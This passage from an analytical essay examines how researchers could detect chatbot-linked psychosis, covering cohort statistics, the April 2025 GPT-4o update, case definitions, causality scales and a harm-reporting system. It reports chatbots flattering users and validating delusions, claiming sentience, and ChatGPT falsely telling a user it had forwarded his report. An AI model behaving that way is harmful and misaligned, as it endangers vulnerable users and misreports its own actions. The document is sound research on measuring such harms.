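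Counting chatbot users as non-users would make an increase in risk harder to detect. If chatbots doubled the risk but 30% of the people classed as non-users were using one, the rate in the comparison group would be 34.6 instead of 26.6. The apparent increase would shrink from 100% to 54%, and each group would need about 200,000 person-years instead of 88,000.

The main problem with cohort studies is confounding, which a larger sample does not reduce. Suppose that isolated people have three times other people's risk of psychosis, and that they make up 27% of chatbot users but 20% of non-users. Users would then have 10% more psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. A study with 6.2 million person-years in each group would probably detect this difference, and researchers might well attribute it to the chatbots. They can adjust for isolation if they have data on it, but health records seldom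 include reliable data. A 10% increase would therefore be hard to interpret, while confounding would be a much less plausible explanation for a doubling.

Relapses may be more practical to study than first episodes. If 20% of patients with an existing psychotic disorder relapsed each year (an invented figure), the same formula gives only about 8,200 person-years per group to detect a 10% rise, because relapses would be so much more common than first episodes. A few large clinics could manage that. Relapses may also account for much of the harm, since Vanderbilt's raters judged that chatbots had mostly amplified existing symptoms. But clinicians would need to establish that heavy chatbot use began before the relapse and was not an early sign of it, a problem that self-controlled studies share. The results also would not measure the risk to people who had never been ill.

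### The April 2025 update as a natural experiment

When a company changes its chatbot for everyone at once, researchers can compare the same population before and after. People's childhoods, genes and loneliness hardly change in a week, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden difference. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks especially promising because OpenAI also reversed it, which lets researchers check whether any change in harms reversed too.

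OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The model became more flattering, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and an extra training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

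Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the old version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users, and puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million.

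If the update increased harm, some measure of harm should have risen around 25 April and fallen by 29 April. Steady growth in users could not easily produce that pattern, and neither could ChatGPT's new memory feature, which stayed after the rollback. The update and the memory feature might still have interacted, since OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse.

The update lasted only about four days. At the background rate, about 1,460 first psychoses would be expected among 500 million users in that time. Detecting a doubling of that rate would require 88,000 person-years of data, so researchers would need four days of health records for about eight million users. Detecting a 10% rise would require records for about 565 million users, more than ChatGPT had. Using a long earlier period as the baseline would roughly halve both numbers of users.

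Delays in diagnosis make this worse. Suppose the update doubled the risk for four days and caused 1,460 extra psychoses, but doctors diagnosed them evenly over the next six months. About 66,000 other users would have had a first psychosis in those six months anyway, so the doubling would appear as a rise of 2%. Slow illnesses are the main obstacle to studying short updates, and this update was probably too short for any effect to be detectable in psychiatric diagnoses.

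OpenAI's logs would be more useful, because a change in what people type could appear within hours. An analysis would need:

- the time at which each user received the update, the altered instructions and the old version
- hours of use per day, and whether the memory feature was on
- flags for delusional or manic messages from one fixed classifier, applied to March, April and May 2025
- a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations that clinicians had read

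The comparison should be with other weekends, because the update was fully live mostly over a Saturday and Sunday, when people may sleep less and chat more. Publicity could also distort the comparison. Users complained while the update was live, and some probably typed absurd claims to see whether ChatGPT would praise them. A classifier might flag these claims as delusions. Researchers could exclude accounts whose strange messages appeared only in those few days, but they would also lose some real, brief episodes.

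Even a clear rise and fall would show only that the update was worse than the version before it. OpenAI staff had already been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o, so the earlier version is a poor substitute for a harmless chatbot.

Researchers could choose which updates to examine by measuring how each one changed the model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and uses a language model to judge which harmful behaviours appear in the replies. If a company published such scores for every update, outsiders would know when to expect a rise in harm, but the scores wouldn't show how many people became ill. If analysts tested health data after every update, they would need a stricter statistical threshold, as vaccine monitors do when they test weekly.

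### Randomised tests with health outcomes

OpenAI ran an A/B test before releasing the April update. In such a test, a company gives two versions to different groups of users, normally at random, and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. A flattering chatbot would tend to do well on all of these measures, even while harming some of its users. A few of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was good.

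The same kind of test could measure harm. Random assignment would remove the confounding that limits cohort studies, because isolated, sleepless and already unwell people would be about equally common in both groups. To detect a doubling of first psychoses, a month-long test would need about 1.1 million users in each group, which is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's users.

It would be wrong for a company to give people a version of a chatbot that it suspected of making them ill. It is easier to justify testing protective features, such as switching off memory or interrupting conversations that have lasted all night. But a protective feature can prevent only the cases that chatbots cause. If chatbots caused two psychoses per 100,000 users a year, a test of even a perfect feature would need about 11 million person-years in each group.

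Testing heavy users would make this practical. If all those extra cases fell among the heaviest 1% of users, that group would have about 227 cases of psychosis per 100,000 people each year. A test would then need about 28,000 person-years in each arm to show that a feature prevented half of the extra cases. The heaviest 1% of ChatGPT's users are 12 million people.

The main weakness is measuring the outcome, because the company doesn't know which users are hospitalized. Its own flags could be misleading. If a less agreeable chatbot questioned a user's delusion, the user might stop mentioning it, and flags would fall even though the user was no better. Surveys could also be misleading. If two groups had equal numbers of affected users, but 50% of them replied in one group and 40% in the other, the first would seem to have 25% more cases. Health records, used with consent, would be much better.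 Even then, users who disliked the restrictions might switch to another company's chatbot, making the feature look less effective than it was.

A staggered release can provide some of the same evidence. Suppose that one country gets a new memory feature in January and a similar country gets it a year later. During the first year, first psychoses rise from 26 to 30 per 100,000 in the first country and from 24 to 26 in the second. The estimated effect of the feature is

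(30 − 26) − (26 − 24) = 2 per 100,000

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a worldwide news story. It fails if the countries' rates would have diverged anyway, and a difference this small could easily result from a new clinic or a change in diagnostic habits. Releasing a feature to paying users before free users creates a worse comparison, because people who pay probably use the chatbot more. A staggered release would become a randomised trial if companies chose the order of groups at random and left months instead of days between them.

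### Counting a more unusual event

Six cases of brain clots with low platelets were enough to pause a vaccine because the combination was so rare. Some chatbot cases also have an unusual feature. In the Human Line accounts, 47 of the 102 people with delusions believed that an AI was conscious. If this belief is rare in psychoses that chatbots didn't cause, counting only cases with it would exclude most of those psychoses.

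Suppose that the background rate of first psychoses with this belief is one per 100,000 a year, and that chatbots cause two extra psychoses per 100,000, 46% of which include the belief. Detecting the increase in psychoses with this belief would take about 2.7 million person-years per group. That is a quarter of the number needed for psychosis in general, mainly because the background rate is lower.

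Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. Bokhari and colleagues begin their history of such delusions in 1810, with a man who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. Several authors have described patients with delusions about the internet who had never used it. A patient could likewise come to believe that a chatbot is conscious after only hearing about one on the news.

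Delusions about technology were increasing before chatbots became popular. Bokhari and colleagues describe an American study of patients treated between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 patients with delusions, 104 had delusions about technology. The odds of having one rose by about 15% a year (95% interval 1% to 31%), which would roughly triple them over eight years. News can change the content of delusions even faster. *A description of COVID-19 related delusional content* reports that a quarter of the patients admitted to one psychiatric unit in the first six months of the pandemic had delusions about COVID-19.

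Delusions about conscious chatbots could therefore become much more common without more people becoming psychotic. To check for this, researchers would also have to count all first psychoses. If chatbots only change what delusions are about, other themes should become less common and the total should stay the same. If chatbots cause psychosis, the total should rise, but detecting that rise takes the very large cohorts that counting the narrower event was meant to avoid.

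An even narrower definition can make the comparison circular. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) discusses whether AI-associated psychosis is a distinct condition, and defines it as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. This definition may help clinicians describe their patients, but people who never use a chatbot cannot meet it. If a study counted only these cases, all of them would be users, and the relative risk would be infinite even if chatbots were harmless. Investigators should identify cases of psychosis without knowing whether the person used a chatbot, then look up chatbot use separately.

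Chat logs could make the conscious-chatbot feature more informative. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, chatbots often claimed or implied that they were sentient. Researchers could count only the psychoses in which the chatbot made this claim before the user expressed any such belief. A news story alone would not produce that sequence. But the chatbot might also make the claim first because a user who already suspected it was conscious asked leading questions.

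## What a chatbot reporting system would need

The statistical methods that can be applied to chatbots require well-described cases and a count of the people using each version of each product. Nobody currently collects both. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) identifies the lack of independent incident reporting as an obstacle to learning about chatbot harms.

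*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system for AI in general. It compares eleven existing systems, most of them for drugs, vaccines, transport and computer security. The paper covers mental illness only briefly, so somebody would have to work out the details for psychological harm.

### Six decisions

According to Gailmard and colleagues, the designers of a reporting system have to answer six questions. The right-hand column gives one possible set of answers for psychological harm.

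| Decision | Possible answer for chatbots |
|---|---|
| Which events | Required: a suicide, serious violence, or a hospital admission for psychosis or mania, if the person had used the chatbot in the previous 30 days. Optional: anything else |
| What information | A short form, with the conversation log added later if the user agrees |
| Who reports | Companies must report severe events they learn of. Users, relatives and clinicians may report anything |
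| How fast | The company secures the log within a day and reports within 15 days |
| Who sees the reports | Staff see everything, approved researchers see reports without names, and the public sees counts |
| Penalties and protections | Fines for hiding a severe event, and none for reporting one promptly and honestly |

Unlike the European code of practice, these rules apply whether or not the company suspects its chatbot. The one-day limit for securing the log matters because users can delete their conversations.

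Gailmard and colleagues want mandatory reporting to cover only severe, narrowly defined events, at least at first. Broad or vague duties could lead companies to comply superficially or overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. But a purely voluntary system would miss too much, so they would require the main developers to report severe events and invite everyone else to report the rest. The FDA's Sentinel system also began with narrow criteria and expanded later. Emotional dependence may be the most common harm from chatbots, but it has no clear threshold like a hospital admission, so reporting it would be voluntary.

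### Protecting people who report

Gailmard and colleagues' main example of protected reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and others can use it to report near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close together. According to Gailmard and colleagues, people who report are shielded from civil liability and from FAA penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. The public can see only anonymised reports.

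A near miss with a chatbot might involve a man who spends three weeks convinced that he must confront a neighbour, until a friend talks him out of it. Nobody is hurt, but the chat log could show how the chatbot encouraged him. Moore and colleagues want companies to share borderline cases like this.

Aviation is an imperfect model because its reporting system protects pilots who might otherwise hide a mistake, whereas the party with most to hide about a chatbot is usually a company facing lawsuits. Gailmard and colleagues suggest sparing companies punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. A company could then avoid a fine, but a family could still sue. A law could go further and keep the report out of court while leaving the conversation log available as evidence. Any more protection would be hard to justify, because a company could avoid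 paying damages for a death by reporting it. Engineers and safety staff who report their own employer's product are more like the pilots, and they probably need the stronger protection.

### What counts as a case

Clinicians have not agreed on a definition of chatbot-associated delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* recommends that psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such experiences work one out by a formal method such as a Delphi process, in which a panel votes on proposals over several rounds. The panel could start from a draft like this:

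*New or clearly worse delusions that last at least a week or lead to urgent psychiatric care, in a person who used a chatbot in the 30 days before the change. A delusion is a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift and that is unusual in the person's own culture.*

| Level | Evidence of delusions | Evidence of chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A psychiatrist examined the person and recorded when the beliefs began | A log covers the 30 days before they began |
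| 2 | A clinician examined the person and recorded delusions | A partial log, screenshots or a detailed account |
| 3 | The user or a relative describes a fixed belief and a change in sleep, work or behaviour | Any account of use |

A case belongs to the highest level for which it meets both requirements. The draft refers to culture because the belief that AI is conscious is no longer rare. *An Echo Chamber of One* cites a July 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. Few of these adults are psychotic. The draft requires delusions rather than psychosis in general because the reported cases seldom involve hallucinations or the muddled speech common in psychosis.

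The levels show how good the evidence is that somebody had delusions and used a chatbot. They are numbered so that nobody confuses them with "probable" and "possible", which drug-safety assessors use for causation. Researchers comparing users with non-users should apply only the middle column, without knowing who used a chatbot, or the definition becomes circular. Suicidal behaviour, mania and dependence would need their own definitions.

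Trials and reporting systems could use the same definitions of adverse events. A rate from a trial could then serve as a rough check on the reports. *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) presents a minimum standard, called AVERT, for British trials of digital mental health tools.

*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a much broader category for sorting reports of all kinds. It covers unintended negative outcomes, from delusions to social withdrawal and overreliance, that are "temporally associated" with the use of digital systems, whether or not those systems caused them. The proposal classifies each event on five axes, applied here to the hypothetical 40-year-old man who went into hospital believing that a chatbot was conscious and had chosen him.

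| Axis | The man's case |
|---|---|
| Type of symptom | Delusions and loss of sleep |
| Presumed mechanism | The chatbot agreed with his beliefs |
| Severity | Hospital admission |
| User's vulnerability | One earlier episode of depression |
| Features of the system | Memory switched on, long conversations allowed |

The taxonomy would be useful for grouping voluntary reports, but it is far too broad to define what companies must report. Staff should leave the mechanism field blank at first. If they enter "the chatbot agreed with his beliefs" based only on a relative's account, a later search of the database would seem to confirm a mechanism that nobody had checked.

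### The minimum report

The man's wife might fill in the form like this.

| Field | What she writes | Who could check or complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | "Early March, when he said it was alive" | The log |
| Diagnosis, and who made it | "Psychosis, from the hospital doctor" | The discharge letter |
| Product and model version | The chatbot's name, but no version | The company |
| Hours of use | "Three or four hours a night since December" | The company |
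| Memory setting | "Don't know" | The company |
| Earlier illness | "Depression at 25" | His family doctor |
| Sleep and drug use | "Hardly slept for ten days. No drugs that I know of" | Hospital notes and tests |
| Consent to retrieve the log | "He is too ill to ask" | The man, when he has recovered |

The company would have to supply three of the eight answers, so a form sent only to a health agency would always be incomplete. Many people will give up on a long form, so it should require only the product, what happened, roughly when, and how to contact the sender.

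A clinician could add what *An Echo Chamber of One* calls a "technological history". This includes whether the patient uses the chatbot at night, has named it, has fallen in love with it or has acted on its advice, and how they respond to time away from it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* also recommends asking whether use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. The clinician should also record whether the sleeplessness or the heavy use came first.

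### One report from start to finish

The wife's form mentions a hospital, so a reviewer at the reporting centre reads it the next day. The report meets level 2 because a doctor has diagnosed delusions and the wife has seen some of the conversations. The reviewer codes the event, sends her a reference number and advice on getting help, and tells the company to preserve the log.

Most forms would describe something less serious, and there could be many of them. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* notes that the growing number of drug reports has already made manual review difficult. Software could sort the forms, putting deaths and hospital admissions first. According to Omachonu and colleagues, drug-safety specialists at the FDA consider AI useful for sorting and coding reports, but want people to check its output before it informs a decision. The centre could also have people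 read a random sample of the low-priority forms to estimate how many serious cases the software had missed.

The staff then check for duplicates. The hospital psychiatrist has also reported the case, as has the company, after the wife's email. All three reports give the man's age and sex and the month of admission, but another man of 40 could share those details. A code that the company attaches to his account would identify him more reliably without revealing his name. The staff merge the three reports into one case and keep all the sources. If patients agreed, researchers could also use such codes to match the centre's cases to hospital records and estimate how many cases nobody had reported.

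The centre then needs the log, but there is a strong privacy objection to collecting it. The man may have written about his marriage, his colleagues and his medical history. His wife cannot consent for him just because she found the conversations, and while he is psychotic he may be unable to decide for himself. So the company keeps a sealed copy, and the centre asks him after he recovers. If he refuses, the case stays at level 2 and the company deletes the copy. If he agrees, he can limit the request to certain months, and staff remove names before anyone else reads it. The Human Line Project similarly removed identifying details, with users' consent, before passing logs to Moore and colleagues. Asking for consent will bias which logs the centre collects, but taking them without permission would probably stop many families from reporting.

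Reading the log would take a long time. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model as a first reader on 100 invented therapy conversations. The model found every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, but missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the AI therapist responded badly to those signs. The test did not cover delusions or conversations longer than 60 turns. A clinician should therefore read at least the weeks around the onset in full.

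#### Did the chatbot cause it?

With the evidence assembled, an assessor judges whether the chatbot contributed to the man's illness. A common scale comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* shows that it can work for something other than a drug, and spells out the main categories:

- **Certain:** there is a clear clinical pattern, with support from the event returning on renewed exposure where such evidence exists.
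- **Probable:** the timing fits, the patient improved after the exposure stopped, and the assessor has ruled out other causes.
- **Possible:** the timing fits, but something else could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing fits poorly and nothing else supports a link.

Two more categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

The man's case is "possible". The log shows that his strange beliefs appeared after weeks of heavy use and that the chatbot agreed with them. But ten days without sleep could also have contributed. He improved in hospital, where he stopped using the chatbot, but he also slept and took antipsychotic drugs there.

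Assessors also use the Naranjo scale, a questionnaire scored in points. The man gets 2 points because the illness followed the exposure and 1 because he improved when the exposure stopped. The result then depends on the question about other causes. If the assessor thinks another cause could explain the illness, the man loses a point and ends with 2. If the assessor can't tell, the man stays at 3. Both scores mean "possible". If the assessor rules out other causes, the man gains 2 points, and his total of 5 means "probable". *Dasatinib-Associated Gastrointestinal Bleeding and Colitis* describes a similar case with a cancer drug, in which the patient's score could be 4 or 7 depending only on the answer to this question.

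Restarting the exposure is normally the most informative test, but nobody could ethically ask the man to go back to the chatbot to see whether he became psychotic. Some patients go back anyway. The woman in *You're Not Crazy*, who had taken stimulants and lost sleep before her first psychosis, became ill again three months after her hospital treatment. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants, whereas her immersive chatbot use had "continued", according to the report. Her relapse is therefore much better evidence about the drugs than about the chatbot.

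Delusions may also continue after a person stops using the chatbot. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* reports a patient who restarted the drug after a two-week break, when about a quarter of it was still in the body, which made the result harder to interpret. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how long a belief that a chatbot encouraged will last after the conversations end, so a delusion that persists does not rule out the chatbot as a cause.

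Most honest assessments will probably rate the chatbot's role as "possible". They are still worth making because they exclude cases in which the delusions clearly began before the chatbot use, and because assessors must record the details of sleep, drug use and timing that later studies will need.

#### From one case to a public notice

Every month, a panel of clinicians and statisticians would look for patterns in the reports. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that questions about such patterns specify who is at risk, what they are exposed to, what counts as harm and what period the question covers. For example, the panel might ask how many adults who talked to this chatbot for more than two hours a day were admitted to hospital with new delusions in each quarter.

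Suppose that the centre has seven such cases among people who used the chatbot's newest version, and two among people who used the previous one. The company's figures show 4 million months of heavy use for the new version and 3.5 million for the old. The ratio of the two rates is

(7/4) / (2/3.5) ≈ 3.1

with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 15. This could be chance, or the result of a news story. But if the chatbot had claimed to be conscious in most of the seven logs before the user raised the idea, the panel would have good reason to call it a signal. It would then ask the company to check whether such claims had become more common, and ask hospitals to look for further cases.

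Without the company's figures, the panel would know only that reports had risen from two to seven. Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage data as the first unsolved problem in their design. Companies should therefore file exposure figures every month, broken down by age group, country, version and hours of use, even when they have no cases to report.

The centre then has to decide whether to tell the public. A false alarm could do harm, because some people use chatbots for support they can't get elsewhere. In Israel, publicity about a thyroid tablet led some patients to stop taking a hormone they needed. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that legal pressure on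 chatbots "merely displaces the conversations", often to places with less oversight.

This argument supports careful wording but only weakly supports secrecy, since journalists will report the cases anyway, usually without a background rate. A useful notice would give the number of cases and users, state that the cause is unknown, and list warning signs such as staying up all night talking to the chatbot. It should omit details that could identify any of the seven people.

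Another objection is that a system that counts only harms will make any product look bad. American advisers could weigh 26 predicted clotting cases from the Johnson & Johnson vaccine against hundreds of prevented deaths, but nobody has comparable figures for chatbots. The centre could collect reports of good experiences on the same form, but 500 of those couldn't be weighed against seven hospital admissions, because both numbers depend on who chose to report. Measuring the benefit requires randomised trials, which the centre could not run itself.

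### Reports, surveys or company data

Gailmard and colleagues would build surveillance around reports of individual events, and *An Echo Chamber of One* also makes such reports central. The argument for starting with surveys and company data instead is that much of the harm may never be reported. Sophie Rottenberg, whose death NPR described, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, so nobody else knew there was anything to report while she was alive.

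Children may be just as private about their chatbot use. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes psychologist Mitch Prinstein's survey of more than 2,000 American middle school pupils. More than half used chatbots, some for reasons that, in Prinstein's words, "they would not share with their parents and teachers". The article also reports that a World Health Organization workshop recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Dependence has no date of onset and no hospital admission, so a reporting form would probably miss most of it, as the news-based databases do.

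A survey can measure common harms fairly well. If 1% of users were dependent on a chatbot, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 100 of them, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points if everybody answered honestly. But the same survey would be useless for a psychosis that affected one user in 50,000, because the expected number of cases in the sample would be 0.2. There would be 24,000 such cases among 1.2 billion users. If people reported only one in a hundred, the centre would still have 240 to study, but it would have to separate them from a much larger number of coincidental cases.

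Reports can also reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. For example, a user who couldn't eat after OpenAI removed GPT-4o complained to the FTC. A survey written before then probably wouldn't have included a question about losing access to a model.

Company data can reveal conversations that no relative or doctor knows about and show exactly when use increased. However, they do not show who was hospitalized, and the company controls them. Detecting rare severe harms therefore requires case reports, measuring dependence requires surveys, and both require the companies' exposure figures. If only one of these could be funded at first, the exposure figures would probably be the best choice, because companies already have them and every other source is hard to interpret without them.

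A chatbot could combine two of these routes by asking a random sample of users every few months how they are. *Digital Mental Health Technology* (Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, 2025), a study for the MHRA, found support for regular check-ins like this in mental health apps. The company would know how many people it had asked, so it could calculate a rate from the answers, which it can't do with reports from a "report a problem" button.

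### Adapting the Yellow Card

*An Echo Chamber of One* proposes adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme to collect reports of mental health harms from AI. Much of the necessary system already exists. Anyone can send a report to the MHRA, and Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* describes a dedicated service for reports about software and AI. The agency has urged family doctors to use this service to report errors by the AI tools in their practices.

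The main obstacle is what the scheme covers. *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, from the British counselling association NCPS, explains that people can report harm from a regulated mental health tool, but that regulators class some products as wellbeing or lifestyle products instead. General-purpose chatbots normally fall outside the rules too. The government would have to extend the scheme to cover products based on how people use them, regardless of what their makers intended.

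People would also have to know the system exists. Humphreys and colleagues spoke to 200 people, including adults with mental health conditions, teenagers and professionals. None of them, including the doctors, thought unprompted of reporting harm from an app to the Yellow Card scheme. In earlier research for the MHRA, only 14% of the public said they knew even a little about it. Many participants said they would just delete a harmful app. Some felt they had no right to complain about something free, and others doubted a regulator would act. Several of these reasons for not reporting would apply even more strongly to ChatGPT, which most people do not think of as a health product.

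The researchers showed participants the Yellow Card website, and almost all were impressed, but they wanted a way to report from inside the app. A chatbot should have a fixed button that sends a form to the reporting centre. The language model should not handle the report, since ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had passed on his report. Participants also wanted a single channel for good and bad experiences, and some suggested a helpline that would take reports and offer support. A helpline would give people a reason to get in touch, whereas people who send a Yellow Card report get no treatment or compensation for doing so.

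Participants recognised that a warning about side effects could put people off an app or even make them notice symptoms they would not otherwise have had, but most still preferred to be told. One said, "It's still better to have the information, even if some people are discouraged."

### Who could run it, and who would pay

The MHRA has drug-safety experience but no authority over general-purpose chatbots. In its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans wants the communications regulator Ofcom to monitor harms from depending on a chatbot and from losing access to one. Ofcom regulates online platforms but does not assess patients. The MHRA could assess cases while Ofcom makes companies supply data.

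No US agency is an obvious choice to run the system. Gailmard and colleagues propose extending existing systems where possible, to avoid duplicated and fragmented reporting. But the FDA covers software only when it is a medical device, and according to GAO, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026. The FTC already receives complaints but has no clinicians to follow them up.

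A chatbot reporting system could usefully divide the work as aviation does, where NASA collects the reports and the FAA punishes offences. A university or public health institute could run the reporting centre, while a regulator enforced the duty to report. Gailmard and colleagues describe a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated responses to software vulnerabilities since shortly after a major computer worm in 1988. They also describe RADAR, a project in which academic researchers found drug reactions that clinical trials and passive surveillance had missed.

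A new group, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, agreed in October 2026 to build shared research infrastructure, according to SmarterArticles. Its expertise would be valuable, but several of its founders are campaigning organisations, and it describes its literature review as an effort "to bridge research and advocacy". Companies could use these links to advocacy to dismiss its findings, so a more neutral body should run the centre.

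The cost of reviewing reports would depend mostly on the number of severe cases. If the centre received 20,000 reports a year, with 1,000 severe cases taking ten hours each and the rest taking ten minutes each, it would need about 13,200 hours of review, or eight full-time reviewers. Software, security, legal work and follow-up studies would probably cost much more than the reviewers.

Governments and charities have so far provided modest sums. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024 for all its work. Medical Device Network's *New MHRA resources prompts clarity on use of digital mental health tools* reports that the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, gave the MHRA and Britain's health-evaluation institute £2 million in November 2025 to improve how they regulate and evaluate digital mental health tools. Grants like this could pay for a pilot, but surveillance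 must continue for as long as people use the products.

A compulsory levy on chatbot companies would fund the centre more reliably. Drug companies already fund much of the FDA's work through fees. Even at $10 million a year, the centre would cost less than one cent for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The law should set the levy by number of users, because a charge for each report would give companies a reason to discourage reporting.
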